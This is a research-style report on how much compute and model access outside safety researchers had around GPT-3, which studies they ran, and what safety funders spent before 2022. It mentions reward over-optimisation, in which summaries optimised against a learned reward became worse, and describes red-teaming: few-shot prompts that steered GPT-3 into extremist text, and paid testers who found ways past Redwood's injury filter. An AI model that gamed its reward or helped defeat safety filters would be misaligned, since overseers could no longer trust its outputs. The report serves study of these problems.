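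Fine-tuning a smaller model took little compute. Lee and colleagues mention that fine-tuning RoBERTa-large, which has about 350 million parameters, on a standard set of 400,000 examples took about seven minutes on one GPU. Many researchers could therefore fine-tune a model but not train one from scratch, so they depended on others to publish the weights.

*Thinking about GPT-3 In-Context Learning for Biomedical IE?* (2022), a university-scale project, compared GPT-3 with three small models at extracting information from medical texts. The small models took a total of 820 GPU-hours on four RTX 2080 Ti gaming cards, and using GPT-3 cost about $1,500. The four cards had 44 GB of memory between them, less than half of what GPT-J needs for ordinary fine-tuning.

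Google offered the largest free supply of compute. Patterson and colleagues say it gave researchers around the world free access to TPUs with a combined speed of about 500 quadrillion FLOP a second. If those chips ran as efficiently as the ones that trained T5, the entire pool could have trained GPT-3 in about three weeks. But many projects shared the pool, so EleutherAI expected to need at least two years with its own allowance.

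Conditions were similar in April 2024, when Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 academics at 35 institutions. They could typically use one to eight GPUs for a few days at a time. Some waited two or three days for a turn, and 41% said their university's cluster did not let them combine several machines for one job. Only 17% trained language or vision models from scratch, and those models had fewer than a billion parameters.

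In that survey, 85% had no budget for renting computers. Universities prefer to buy them because long-term rental costs more. A machine with eight 80 GB A100s cost less than $200,000 to own, compared with about $650,000 to reserve from Amazon for five years. But a researcher who needs 40 cards for one week would spend far less by renting them than by buying five of these machines. Renting would cost about $10,000 to $34,000 at the prices above, which most of these researchers had no budget for. It seems likely, though not certain, that lacking a rental budget was equally common in 2021.

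Neither survey used a random sample, and people frustrated by a lack of GPUs may have been more likely to reply. Lee and colleagues also received no responses from Africa. The shares could be far off, but not by enough to suggest that an ordinary research group could train a model like GPT-3.

### Was there a gap between universities and industry?

Ahmed and Wahed (2020), in *The De-democratization of AI*, studied 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences. After deep learning took off in 2012, large technology firms and elite universities (the top 50 in the QS university rankings) increased their presence at the main AI conferences. Ahmed and Wahed attribute the growing gap between large firms and non-elite universities to unequal access to computing power, which they call the "compute divide". They support this with publication counts and a text analysis of the papers, but they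 did not count GPUs.

Ganguli and colleagues looked directly at computation, using a dataset of large AI training runs that they labelled as academic or industrial, mainly by where the first author worked. Computation in the largest experiments had grown more than 300,000-fold in a decade, and academia's share of these experiments had fallen sharply. About ten years earlier, a graduate student had trained AlexNet, then one of the largest models, on a desktop computer with two GPUs for a few thousand dollars.

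Their labels tilt the comparison somewhat towards industry, because they counted anyone with both a company and a university post as industrial. They argued that people with access to both usually use the company's computers. The dataset, which they warned was incomplete, also leaves out models that companies run privately, for example in search engines, so the true gap may have been even larger. A later study, *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024), similarly found that purely academic teams had become rarer in the most compute-intensive research, especially on large general-purpose models.

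Lee and colleagues found no significant evidence that industry researchers in general had more GPUs than academics, which seems to contradict this. But 15 of their 229 respondents had more than 100 GPUs each, and together had 86% of all the GPUs in the survey. Only about five had 1,000 or more. The averages for industry and academia are therefore a poor guide to who could train a very large model. Most company researchers could not have trained GPT-3 either, and the important gap was between a handful of organisations and everyone else.

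Universities also differed in their resources. Berkeley, where the Center for Human-Compatible AI was based, belongs to the elite group in Ahmed and Wahed's study. A safety researcher at a less wealthy university, or without a university affiliation, would usually have had far fewer resources.

### The proposal for a national research cloud

In 2020 and 2021, American academics and politicians discussed a national research cloud that would give researchers free or heavily subsidised computing. In a law that took effect in January 2021, Congress called for a task force to plan a National AI Research Resource, and the White House launched the task force that June. Stanford researchers published their own detailed proposal the same year. Canada already had a national service for academic computing, Compute Canada.

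Ganguli and colleagues supported the idea and argued that the cost was small compared with costs in other sciences. They put the cost of training a model like GPT-3 at roughly $1 million to $10 million, which agrees with the calculations above. The Large Hadron Collider had cost $5 billion to build, and the Square Kilometre Array, a radio telescope, was expected to cost about $1 billion.

The comparison shows that governments could afford such a model. But a language model may be out of date within two years, while a collider serves thousands of physicists for decades. The operators of a research cloud would have to keep buying new hardware. Ganguli and colleagues also said that universities would need money to hire and keep engineers who might otherwise go to companies.

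They considered the objection that giving more people the means to build large models could make AI less safe, since developers would find it harder to coordinate. They thought the added risk was small, because companies were already building these models for profit and academics had less reason to sell them. Their view is plausible for models of GPT-3's size, which at least nine organisations had announced by early 2022.

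The American plan for a research cloud came too late to help anyone in 2021, because the task force delivered its final report only in January 2023. Even if the cloud had been running, it would have provided computing time but not GPT-3's weights, so researchers who wanted to study the internals of a model that size would still have had to train their own, as BigScience did.

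## What safety research did outsiders do with the models they had?

Outside researchers published a fair amount of safety-relevant work on large language models between mid-2020 and the end of 2021. Most of it tested GPT-3's replies to prompts, which the API allowed. Very little studied the internals of a large model, and hardly any trained one from human feedback.

The earliest of the main studies, *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models* (McGuffie and Newhouse, 2020), came from the Middlebury Institute and examined whether extremists could use GPT-3 to write propaganda. *Persistent Anti-Muslim Bias in Large Language Models* (Abid, Farooqi and Zou, 2021) measured how often GPT-3 linked Muslims with violence. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021), from Berkeley, tested models on competition problems.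 *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (Perez, Kiela and Cho, 2021) checked how far it was true that language models could learn a task from a few examples, as other researchers had reported. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) measured how often models repeat popular misconceptions, using questions written to invite them. Two non-profits, Ought and Redwood Research, also ran projects on language models.

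| Study | Models | Access | Where the researchers worked | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McGuffie and Newhouse, September 2020 | GPT-3, compared with GPT-2 | API; GPT-2 weights | Middlebury Institute | A few examples were enough to make GPT-3 write extremist text |
| Abid and colleagues, January 2021 | GPT-3 | API | Stanford, McMaster | 66 of 100 stories about Muslims were violent |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, March 2021 | GPT-2, GPT-3 | GPT-2 weights; API | Berkeley | Models solved 3.0% to 6.9% of the problems |
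| Perez and colleagues, May 2021 | GPT-3, GPT-2 and others | API; weights of the others | New York University, Facebook | Earlier studies had overestimated learning from a few examples |
| Lin and colleagues, September 2021 | GPT-3, GPT-Neo, GPT-J, GPT-2, a T5 model | API; weights of the others | Oxford, OpenAI | The best model was truthful on 58% of questions, a person on 94% |
| Ought's RAFT benchmark, September 2021 | GPT-3 and smaller models | API; weights of the others | Ought and several other institutions | GPT-3 did worse than non-expert people at practical classification tasks |
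| Redwood's injury project, begun in 2021 | GPT-Neo, DeBERTa | Weights | Redwood Research | A filter removed nearly all injuries from ordinary stories, but people could still defeat it |

Three of the first five studies credit OpenAI's academic access programme: the Middlebury study, Perez and colleagues' study, and TruthfulQA. So OpenAI accepted some work closely related to alignment, although it had not listed alignment among the programme's research areas. Two of the five were not purely outside work, since they had co-authors at AI labs, Jacob Hilton at OpenAI and Douwe Kiela at Facebook AI Research. Several of the researchers were not safety researchers in the narrow sense. McGuffie and Newhouse, for example, studied terrorism.

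### Extremist text and anti-Muslim bias

In 2019, the Middlebury researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on the manifestos of mass shooters. This took 10 to 12 hours on a rented machine, and the resulting model kept the tone of a manifesto whatever they asked. With GPT-3, they only had to change the prompt. When they asked neutral questions about the QAnon conspiracy theory, GPT-3 gave mostly factual answers. After they put a few conspiratorial answers in front of the same questions, its answers read like a believer's.

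McGuffie and Newhouse printed the first or second output for each prompt to avoid picking the most alarming ones. But they judged the text themselves and did not test how readers reacted to it. Their study is good evidence that GPT-3 made this kind of text easier to produce, but weak evidence about how many people it might radicalise.

Abid and colleagues gave GPT-3 the words "Two Muslims walked into a" 100 times, and 66 of the continuations contained violent words. When they replaced "Muslims" with "Christians", about 15% did. They also wanted to look at GPT-3's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model, but the API did not provide them, so they had the model complete an analogy instead. It matched "Muslim" with "terrorist" 23% of the time.

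Their count of violent stories was crude. It matched words such as "shot" and "ax" even inside longer words, so a story in which two men order shots of vodka would have counted as violent. This could have raised the figures for every religious group, but it is unlikely to explain a gap of about 50 percentage points.

They also found a partial remedy that needed only the API, which was to put a sentence such as "Muslims are hard-working" before the prompt. Across the 50 adjectives they tried, this reduced the share of violent continuations to 46% on average, and the best six reduced it to 20%. Words like "calm" had little effect. The adjectives that worked changed the subject. When the adjective was "luxurious", for example, the continuations tended to be about money.

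Tests on later models gave mixed results. *Muslim-Violence Bias Persists in Debiased GPT Models* (Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney, 2023) repeated the test on InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had fine-tuned to follow instructions, and found few violent continuations. Violent continuations became several times more frequent when the prompts used common Muslim names instead of the word "Muslim". ChatGPT showed a much stronger bias than InstructGPT with either kind of prompt.

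### Why did larger models score worse on TruthfulQA?

A model may give a false answer because it has learned too little, as when GPT-3 gets a multiplication wrong. It may also give a false answer because people often write it, which makes it a likely continuation of the question. Lin and colleagues call this second kind an imitative falsehood. If they are right about the cause, larger models should make fewer mistakes of the first kind but repeat more misconceptions, because they predict human text better.

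TruthfulQA contains 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories. One question is what happens if you smash a mirror. The smallest GPT-3 model produced a description of mirrors, and the largest produced a warning of seven years of bad luck. An answer counted as truthful if it contained no false claims, so "No comment" was truthful but not informative.

The best result came from the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers. It was truthful on 58% of questions, but both truthful and informative on only 21%. The human figures were 94% and 87%, though they came from one person who answered 250 of the questions with internet access.

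Within each family of models, the largest were generally the least truthful. The largest of EleutherAI's models, for instance, was 17% less truthful than one about 60 times smaller. There are three obvious objections to reading this as a general fact about size:

- Lin and colleagues produced 437 of the questions by trying them on the largest GPT-3 and dropping those it reliably got right, which could make that model look worse than the others. But they did not filter the questions with EleutherAI's models, and those showed a similar trend.
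- Small models may seem truthful because they give irrelevant answers. To some extent they did, since larger models were more informative. In a multiple-choice version, where a model cannot avoid the question, GPT-J still scored 12% lower than a version with 125 million parameters. However, no model did significantly better than guessing on this version.
- The questions may have confused the models with odd wording. When the researchers changed one to three words so that a question became ordinary trivia, larger models did better than smaller ones.

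The evidence for imitative falsehoods in models trained only to predict text is therefore fairly good, and part of it depends on having GPT-J as well as GPT-3. Companies later ran the test on newer models, including OpenAI's InstructGPT and DeepMind's Gopher. These did better than the original models, as Lin and colleagues had expected of models with other kinds of training, but still scored far below humans.

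TruthfulQA used very little compute. If a question and the examples before it took 300 tokens, one run of all 817 questions on Davinci would have cost about $15. The researchers wrote the questions and judged the answers themselves, which took most of the effort. They also used OpenAI's fine-tuning to train a 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 as an automatic judge, and its verdicts matched the human ones 90% to 96% of the time.

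### Mathematics problems

Hendrycks and colleagues collected 12,500 problems from American school competitions, with worked solutions. They gave several university students 20 of the problems each. One who disliked mathematics got 40% right, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90%. The largest GPT-2 did best among the models, solving 6.9%, while the largest GPT-3 solved 5.2%.

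GPT-2 did better than GPT-3 because Hendrycks and colleagues could train it on more text. They first trained it on 23 gigabytes of exercises, which was more than OpenAI's API could handle, and then fine-tuned it on the competition problems. This took eight A100s less than a day per model. A GPT-2 with 0.1 billion parameters that had been trained on the exercises did about as well as a fine-tuned Curie that had not. The researchers took Curie to have 13 billion parameters and concluded that the exercises helped as much as a 130-fold increase in size. If EleutherAI's estimate of Curie's size is right, the factor was closer to 67.

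They also predicted that a model would need about 10^35 parameters to reach 40% if the trend continued. The GPT-2 scores give roughly the same number:

1. Going from 0.1 to 1.5 billion parameters raised accuracy from 5.4% to 6.9%, or about 1.28 points for each tenfold increase in size.
2. Getting from 6.9% to 40% takes another 33.1 points, which is about 26 tenfold increases.
3. Multiplying 1.5 billion by 10^26 gives about 10^35.

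This extrapolates a long way from a difference of 1.5 points. *MathNet* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 78.4% of a set of Olympiad-level problems. Hendrycks and colleagues did say that better algorithms could achieve what size alone could not, so later progress does not contradict their main claim. But outsiders who could train only small models had little basis for predicting what large ones would do.

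"Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" also reported that GPT-2's accuracy fell from 6.9% to 5.3% when it wrote out its reasoning before answering. The GPT-3 prompts didn't include worked solutions because there was no room for them. In January 2022, researchers at Google reported that examples with written-out reasoning helped very large models a lot but barely helped small ones. Outsiders could have tried this through the API with shorter problems, so in this case they lacked the idea.

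Most of this work measured ability rather than safety. The closest it came to safety was a test of whether GPT-2's confidence indicated when its answers were wrong. Its confidence was often close to 100%, and was higher for a correct answer than for an incorrect one only 68.8% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

### How well did models learn from a few examples?

Researchers who said that GPT-3 could learn a task from five examples had often used many more to choose the prompt's wording. Perez and colleagues asked how well models did when the researcher had only those five examples. They tested nine models on 41 kinds of fact, such as where people were born, with about 12 wordings for each.

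One of their methods was cross-validation. The researcher hides each of five examples in turn, shows the model the other four, and records −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the hidden answer. The researcher then picks the wording with the lowest average. This closed only 20% to 40% of the gap between an average wording and the best one. With the largest GPT-3, it found the best wording 21% of the time, compared with 9% by chance.

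This is a warning to safety researchers who test what a model can do, because a badly chosen prompt can hide an ability and a carefully tuned one can exaggerate how easily the model shows it. The experiments used the probabilities that the API returned, so they did not need GPT-3's weights. If EleutherAI's estimates are right, Perez and colleagues overestimated the size of three of the four GPT-3 models, but the result held at every size, so the error hardly matters.

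Cost did limit one of their experiments, which tested whether 10 to 40 examples would be enough. They left out the larger GPT-3 models because the API made it "prohibitively costly". The 41 kinds of fact, 12 wordings, 120 orderings of the examples and five sets of examples make about 295,000 calls for each prompt length. If each fact takes ten tokens, a rough estimate for the five longer prompt lengths is 350 million tokens, or $21,000 on Davinci at 6 cents per 1,000 tokens.

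### Ought and Redwood

The GPT-3 API suited Ought's research assistant, Elicit, well because Elicit needed a capable model that would answer prompts and, later, learn from examples. Ought's staff and researchers elsewhere also published RAFT, a set of 11 classification tasks that people actually needed done, with 50 labelled examples for each. Non-expert people beat GPT-3 by an average of 0.11 on F1, a score from 0 to 1 that rewards a classifier for finding the right cases without raising false alarms.

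Redwood's project came closer to the kind of work Cotra had asked for. Redwood was a new non-profit led in part by Buck Shlegeris, who had persuaded Connor Leahy not to publish his copy of GPT-2. In 2021 Redwood set out to build a system that would continue a story without ever describing an injury, while writing as well as before. It used this otherwise unimportant task to practise making a model reliable even when someone is trying to make it fail, because a single failure of a much more powerful system could be a disaster.

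Redwood used EleutherAI's 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo, fine-tuned on fan fiction, to continue stories. A smaller Microsoft model, DeBERTa, checked each continuation and rejected any that seemed to contain an injury. Redwood then paid people to find injuries that DeBERTa missed and trained it on those cases.

Daniel Ziegler and colleagues reported in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022) that, even before training on missed injuries, the filter reduced the share of continuations with injuries from 2.4% to 0.003% on ordinary stories. Training on the missed injuries roughly doubled the time people needed to find a new failure, from 13 to 26 minutes with a software tool that suggested changes and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. The filter was still far from perfect, and Redwood later said that its first account had been too positive.

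Redwood chose small open models even though it had staff, contractors and money. It needed the weights to train the filter repeatedly, but there is no sign that it needed a model as large as GPT-3. Some of its experience came from inside the companies, since Ziegler had worked on OpenAI's summarising model.

### What only the companies did

In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Cotra wrote that the work she wanted had only just become possible, and mostly inside companies. Her main example was OpenAI's summarising model. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, first fine-tuned it on Reddit posts and their summaries, and then repeated three steps:

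1. People saw two summaries of the same post and chose the better one. OpenAI published 64,832 of these comparisons.
2. A reward model learned to give each summary y of a post x a score r(x, y). The probability that people prefer summary A to summary B is taken to be σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Training lowers −log of the probability given to the choice people actually made.
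3. Reinforcement learning adjusted the summarising model to raise r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)]. Here π is the probability that the new model writes the summary, π₀ is the same probability before reinforcement learning, and β sets the penalty for drifting away from the original.

People preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to those written by the Reddit users 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only imitated human summaries, the figure was 43%. Stiennon and colleagues also found that when the penalty was too weak, raising the score eventually produced summaries that people liked less. This is a small, measurable case of a problem safety researchers had long worried about, in which a system is optimized for an imperfect measure of what people want.

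No outsider published comparable experiments before 2022, though these experiments did not use the largest GPT-3 model. The summarising models had 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters, and the largest reward model had 13 billion. From June 2021, outsiders could download GPT-J, which is almost as large as the bigger summarising model.

Compute was not an overwhelming obstacle either. Fine-tuning the 6.7-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning took about 320 GPU-days, or $11,500 at Li's price of $1.50 per GPU-hour. The method keeps four models in memory and trains two of them. At 16 bytes per parameter for those two and 2 bytes for the others, the models need about 240 GB, not counting activations. Hendrycks and colleagues had eight A100s at Berkeley, with at least 320 GB of memory in total.

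Outsiders would have found the human work harder to match. OpenAI paid labellers for thousands of hours of comparisons, trained them, answered their questions in a shared chat room and kept checking their judgements. At $20 an hour, 5,000 hours of labelling would have cost $100,000, several times as much as the final training run. An outsider could have reused the published comparisons to repeat the experiment, but not to study a new task. The table shows how this project differed from the outside studies.

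| Study | Computing | Main human work |
|---|---|---|
| McGuffie and Newhouse | API | Choosing prompts and judging the replies |
| Abid and colleagues | API | Designing prompts and a list of violent words |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Eight A100s for under a day per model; API | Collecting problems, solutions and exercises |
| Perez and colleagues | Hundreds of thousands of short API calls | Designing and comparing selection methods |
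| Lin and colleagues | API | Writing 817 questions and judging the answers |
| Stiennon and colleagues | About 320 GPU-days for one model | Thousands of hours of paid comparisons |

Company researchers sometimes used small models for safety work, even though they had large ones. In December 2021, a team at Anthropic published *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, an influential interpretability paper about models with at most two layers, which a student could have trained.

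### Did better access change the research in 2022?

By early 2022, anyone in a supported country could use and fine-tune GPT-3 without a waiting list, and researchers could download GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B. Some outsiders then published work that had been impossible before, but several of the best-known papers of 2022 relied mostly on older models, which suggests that access may not have been the main obstacle.

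Kevin Meng and colleagues, mostly at American universities, published *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* in February 2022. They wanted to know where a model stores a fact, such as that the Space Needle is in Seattle. Their method works as follows:

1. Run the model on "The Space Needle is in downtown" and save all its activations.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle", so that it no longer predicts "Seattle".
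3. Repeat the noisy run many times, each time restoring the saved activations in one place. If "Seattle" comes back, the activations in that place carry the fact.

They then changed the weights of a single layer so that the model treated the Space Needle as being in another city. API users couldn't have done any of this. But the main experiments used the largest GPT-2, which had been public since November 2019, so somebody could have done them before GPT-3 existed. The newer models mattered more for the group's October 2022 follow-up, which changed thousands of facts at once in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B.

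Collin Burns and colleagues took up a question even closer to Cotra's in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, published in December 2022. They looked for a model's knowledge in its activations instead of its answers. For each yes-or-no question, they gave the model one text that answered "yes" and one that answered "no". They trained a small classifier to turn the activations for these texts into probabilities of being true, p₁ and p₂, by minimising

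(p₁ − (1 − p₂))² + min(p₁, p₂)².

The squared bracket is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for opposite answers. The other term stops the classifier from calling everything 50% likely. The classifier needs no labels showing which answers are correct. Across six models and ten sets of questions, it was on average about 4 percentage points more accurate than asking the model directly. Researchers at DeepMind later showed that the method can pick up prominent features other than truth.

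One of the six models was GPT-J, but at least three, including T5, were public by the end of 2020. Burns had also worked on the mathematics paper at Berkeley in 2021, so he already had access to the API, several A100s and capable colleagues. In between, the problem became better known. In December 2021, Christiano's new Alignment Research Center published *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a long report co-authored by Cotra on how to extract the knowledge stored in a model.

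In late 2022, Redwood researchers and their collaborators traced how the smallest version of GPT-2 identifies which of two people a sentence is about. OpenAI had released that model in February 2019.

Access to GPT-3 made more difference to work on feedback. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), which Perez and Cho helped to write, describes a way to train models using written criticism. A person explains what is wrong with a summary, a model writes several improved versions, and software picks the one that best matches the criticism. OpenAI's fine-tuning service made it possible to then train GPT-3 to imitate the chosen versions. With only 100 pieces of criticism, this method produced summaries that people preferred to human-written ones 51% of the time (give or take 5 points), compared with 19% for the unmodified GPT-3 and 35% for InstructGPT.

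This method worked around the lack of reinforcement learning on the API. Outsiders could hardly have done the same experiment in 2020, because most users could not fine-tune GPT-3 until mid-2021 and the method also needed a model that could follow written criticism.

This comparison relies on a few prominent papers, not a count of the field. Projects take months, so some work that appeared in 2022 must have begun with the access people had in 2021. Better access also coincided with new ideas and more people entering the field, and the success of GPT-3 had made existing researchers more interested in language models.

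Still, the examples suggest that different kinds of research faced different obstacles. A lack of people and ideas seems to have limited interpretability more than a lack of access did, since GPT-2 was available throughout and few safety researchers studied it closely. The API was enough for prompt-based tests once OpenAI had approved an account. Lack of access probably limited research on training from human feedback more than the other kinds, at least until GPT-J came out. After that, an outside group would mainly have needed engineers and money for labelling.

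Published papers may understate the effect of the barriers, because they come from people who got past them. A count of papers misses a researcher who waited months for an account, or who dropped an idea because it needed GPT-3's weights. If outsiders had been able to examine GPT-3 itself, they might also have had ideas that they could not have got from studying GPT-2.

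## How much did safety funders spend on model access and compute before 2022?

Charitable funders probably spent tens of millions of dollars a year on AI safety between 2019 and 2021, but their public grant records show very little spending on compute or model access. The clearest case is a 2021 grant of up to $200,000, which also covered researchers' salaries. Actual spending must be higher, because organisations could use general-purpose grants for GPUs or API bills without the funder recording it.

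### How much money was there?

The largest funder was Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), whose money came mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites two estimates for the whole field. The careers charity 80,000 Hours used Open Philanthropy's grants database to estimate that effective altruists spent about $40 million on AI safety in 2019. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord put spending on reducing risks from AI at $10 million to $50 million in 2020.

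Open Philanthropy records the full value of a grant when it makes the award, so its totals for single years can be misleading. In 2019, for example, it committed $55 million over five years to a new policy centre at Georgetown, and in 2021 it committed about $11 million over five years to Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. The Georgetown grant also shows that much of the money went to policy research, which had little use for GPUs.

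Two smaller funders supported many of the same people. The Long-Term Future Fund spent $1.4 million in 2020 and expected to spend $3 million to $8 million in 2021 (Long-Term Future Fund, *May 2021*, 2021). Those sums covered pandemics and other causes as well as AI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund got most of its money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. It had given roughly $53 million to AI safety by the end of 2023, about $30 million of it in 2023 alone, so it averaged at most about $6 million a year from 2019 to 2022.

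*SFF grants*, a list of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's awards, includes general support grants in 2019 of $260,000 to the web forum LessWrong and $130,000 to the Future of Life Institute.

The table shows some of the main grants for technical research, including two from before 2019 and the awards that followed Open Philanthropy's 2021 call for proposals.

| Date | Recipient | Amount | Main purpose |
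|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | $5.56 million over five years | Launching an academic centre |
| 2017 | OpenAI | $30 million over three years | General support, with a board seat for the funder |
| 2019 to 2021 | Three classes of Open Phil AI Fellows | $5.6 million | Support for PhD students |
| December 2019 | Jacob Steinhardt's group, Berkeley | $1.1 million over three years | Students |
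| 2021 | Percy Liang's group, Stanford | $1.5 million over three years | Alignment research |
| 2021 | David Krueger's group, Cambridge | Up to $200,000 | Computing and salaries |
| 2021 | Redwood Research | $9.4 million | General support |
| April 2022 | Projects from the 2021 call | $14.5 million, later revised to $16.6 million | Alignment research on deep learning |

### What did universities get?

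Open Philanthropy supported the Berkeley centre mainly to build up AI safety as an academic field. It hoped that a centre at a major university would make the subject more respectable and give researchers somewhere to learn about it. It also thought Stuart Russell was more focused on the risks it worried about than any other academic of similar seniority it knew of.

The grant came to about $1.1 million a year, less than the $1.5 million to $2 million Russell thought the centre could spend in its first year and the roughly $7 million a year he thought it could eventually spend. The proposed research included inferring people's values from their behaviour and handling vaguely defined terms such as "health". GPT-3 was still almost four years away, so nobody could have budgeted for it. At Li's published estimate of $4.6 million, training one copy would have used 83% of the five-year grant.

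Open Philanthropy also funded individual PhD students. Its *Open Phil AI Fellowship* records $2.325 million for the 2019 class, $2.3 million for 2020 and $1 million for 2021. The 2021 award supported four people for five years, or about $50,000 each per year. The four came from 397 applicants, according to *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2021 Class*.

Some of this money helped outsiders study language models. The 2020 class included Dan Hendrycks and Ethan Perez, who led the 2021 studies of mathematics problems and of learning from a few examples. Steinhardt, who helped write the mathematics paper, had received $1,111,000 for students working on robustness, value learning and related subjects, according to Longterm Wiki's *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research (2019)*. Open Philanthropy was therefore paying researchers who used GPT-3, though it had not set up a fund for that purpose.

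Open Philanthropy gave a similar reason for supporting Percy Liang's group in 2021. Longterm Wiki's *Stanford University — AI Alignment Research (2021)* quotes it as hoping for progress on technical problems and a supply of younger researchers who would go on to work on alignment.

### The grant for GPUs at Cambridge

David Krueger, whose work on hidden incentives had used small simulations, joined the University of Cambridge in 2021 and asked the Long-Term Future Fund for money for PhD students and computing. His new lab had only about two GPUs per student, spread across small servers and workstations. A student there told the fund that the shortage limited which experiments people could attempt and wasted their time.

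The fund awarded Krueger up to $200,000 and expected to get back as much as $120,000 if the Survival and Flourishing Fund also supported him. He could decide how much to spend on computers. Khandelwal and colleagues later reported a price of under $200,000 for a machine with eight 80 GB A100s, so even the whole grant would have bought little more than one. Such a machine would have been a big improvement for a group with two GPUs per student and plenty for fine-tuning GPT-J, but not enough to train a model like GPT-3.

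Adam Gleave, who assessed the application, gave reasons mostly about people. He thought Berkeley's centre was the only academic laboratory with a critical mass of researchers in technical AI safety. A new laboratory would let students who already cared about safety work on it during their PhDs, and might interest AI researchers with no connection to effective altruism. He guessed that its graduates would save six months to a year of reading and preparation compared with students trained elsewhere.

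Krueger's award was one of 27, totaling $1.65 million, that the Long-Term Future Fund announced that spring. None of the other descriptions mentions computing resources. The closest is a $48,000 grant for the Berkeley centre to hire research engineers. The fund gave more to a single PhD student, Amon Elders, who received $250,000.

In explaining how he valued small grants to PhD students, Gleave said he would have been very glad to pay $50 for an extra hour of a typical junior safety researcher's time, but would have leaned against paying $200. At Li's price, $50 would have rented a V100 for 33 hours. The fund did not publish a similar estimate of how much research an extra GPU would produce, though one would have helped it choose between funding computers and salaries.

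### What did the OpenAI grant buy?

In *OpenAI general support* (2017), Open Philanthropy announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI, then a non-profit, at $10 million a year for three years. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, was to join OpenAI's board and, with another board member, oversee its safety and governance work. According to a critical post, *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined.

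Open Philanthropy expected the partnership to do more good than the money. It thought that if advanced AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI might have far more influence over the outcome than organisations that only worked on safety. A seat on the board would let Open Philanthropy encourage alignment research, learn about the field and get to know leading researchers. It also hoped to improve connections between OpenAI and groups such as Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

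Open Philanthropy did not mention model access for outside researchers in its write-up of the grant, which is unsurprising because OpenAI had not yet published the first GPT in March 2017. The three years of funding were also due to end around when GPT-3 appeared. Karnofsky stayed on OpenAI's board until 2021 and could have argued for better access, but there is no public evidence that he did or that the grant got anyone an account.

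It is also unclear how much Open Philanthropy could have demanded. OpenAI first approached it about funding safety research, and Open Philanthropy then proposed the larger grant and the partnership. According to a participant in the forum discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, OpenAI's Sam Altman treated the offer as a friendly invitation and did not seem to need the money badly. The participant said Karnofsky used his position to get OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance. That could have mattered a great deal, but university researchers could not use it to run experiments.

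The two organisations also had close personal ties. Open Philanthropy disclosed that two of its technical advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, worked at OpenAI and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. These ties gave Open Philanthropy unusually good ways to learn what OpenAI was doing. When OpenAI later restricted GPT-3, Open Philanthropy could easily have asked about access for its grantees, though OpenAI might have refused.

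### Redwood, MIRI and Anthropic

The largest safety grant of 2021 that clearly supported outside experiments on language models went to Redwood Research. Open Philanthropy recommended four grants totalling $9.42 million for general support, which Redwood could spend on whatever it needed, including computers, staff and the people it paid to find failures in its injury filter. Redwood built the filter from small public models, so access to GPT-3 cannot have been the project's main expense.

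In November 2021, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) offered $200,000 for the first parts of a dataset and another $1 million for anyone who could produce the data on a large scale. It wanted writers to create long text adventures, like those in AI Dungeon, and to write down the thoughts behind each step. MIRI hoped that a model trained on these stories would show its own reasoning in readable text.

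MIRI could afford the offer because, earlier in 2021, it had received about $15.6 million in cryptocurrency from an anonymous donor and about $4 million from Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. The offer was nearly as large as the Long-Term Future Fund's entire spending in 2020. But the money was for writing rather than model access or compute, and the offer came too late in 2021 to have paid for much that year.

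A much larger sum went to Anthropic, which Dario and Daniela Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded in 2021. Tallinn led its $124 million funding round that May, and Moskovitz also invested. Anthropic planned research that needed a lot of computing, so this is the clearest case before 2022 of safety-minded donors paying for large-scale AI experiments.

But they were investors who received shares and might make a profit, so the $124 million does not belong in a total for philanthropic grants. The money also did not give outside researchers access to a model. Anthropic had no public model in 2021, and a researcher who joined the company to use its computers would no longer have been an outsider.

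### Did Open Philanthropy change its mind in 2021?

In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (March 2021), Cotra wrote that Open Philanthropy was not seeking grant applications on the subject. As an institution, it was very uncertain whether to prioritize this work. If it did, it would also have to decide where the work should take place and how to structure the funding.

About seven months later, it invited applications. abergal (2021), in *Open Philanthropy 2021 AI Alignment RFP*, posted the call on 28 October. Anyone could apply, including independent researchers and people in industry. Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment* offered up to $1 million per project over as long as two years, and listed four areas:

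- measuring and forecasting risks, such as models finding ways to score well without doing what their designers wanted
- improving human feedback on tasks that people find hard to judge
- interpretability, with particular interest in methods that work on larger models
- making models truthful and honest

Cotra helped write the section on human feedback, which is close to what she had asked for in March. Owain Evans, who had worked on *TruthfulQA*, helped with the section on truthful AI.

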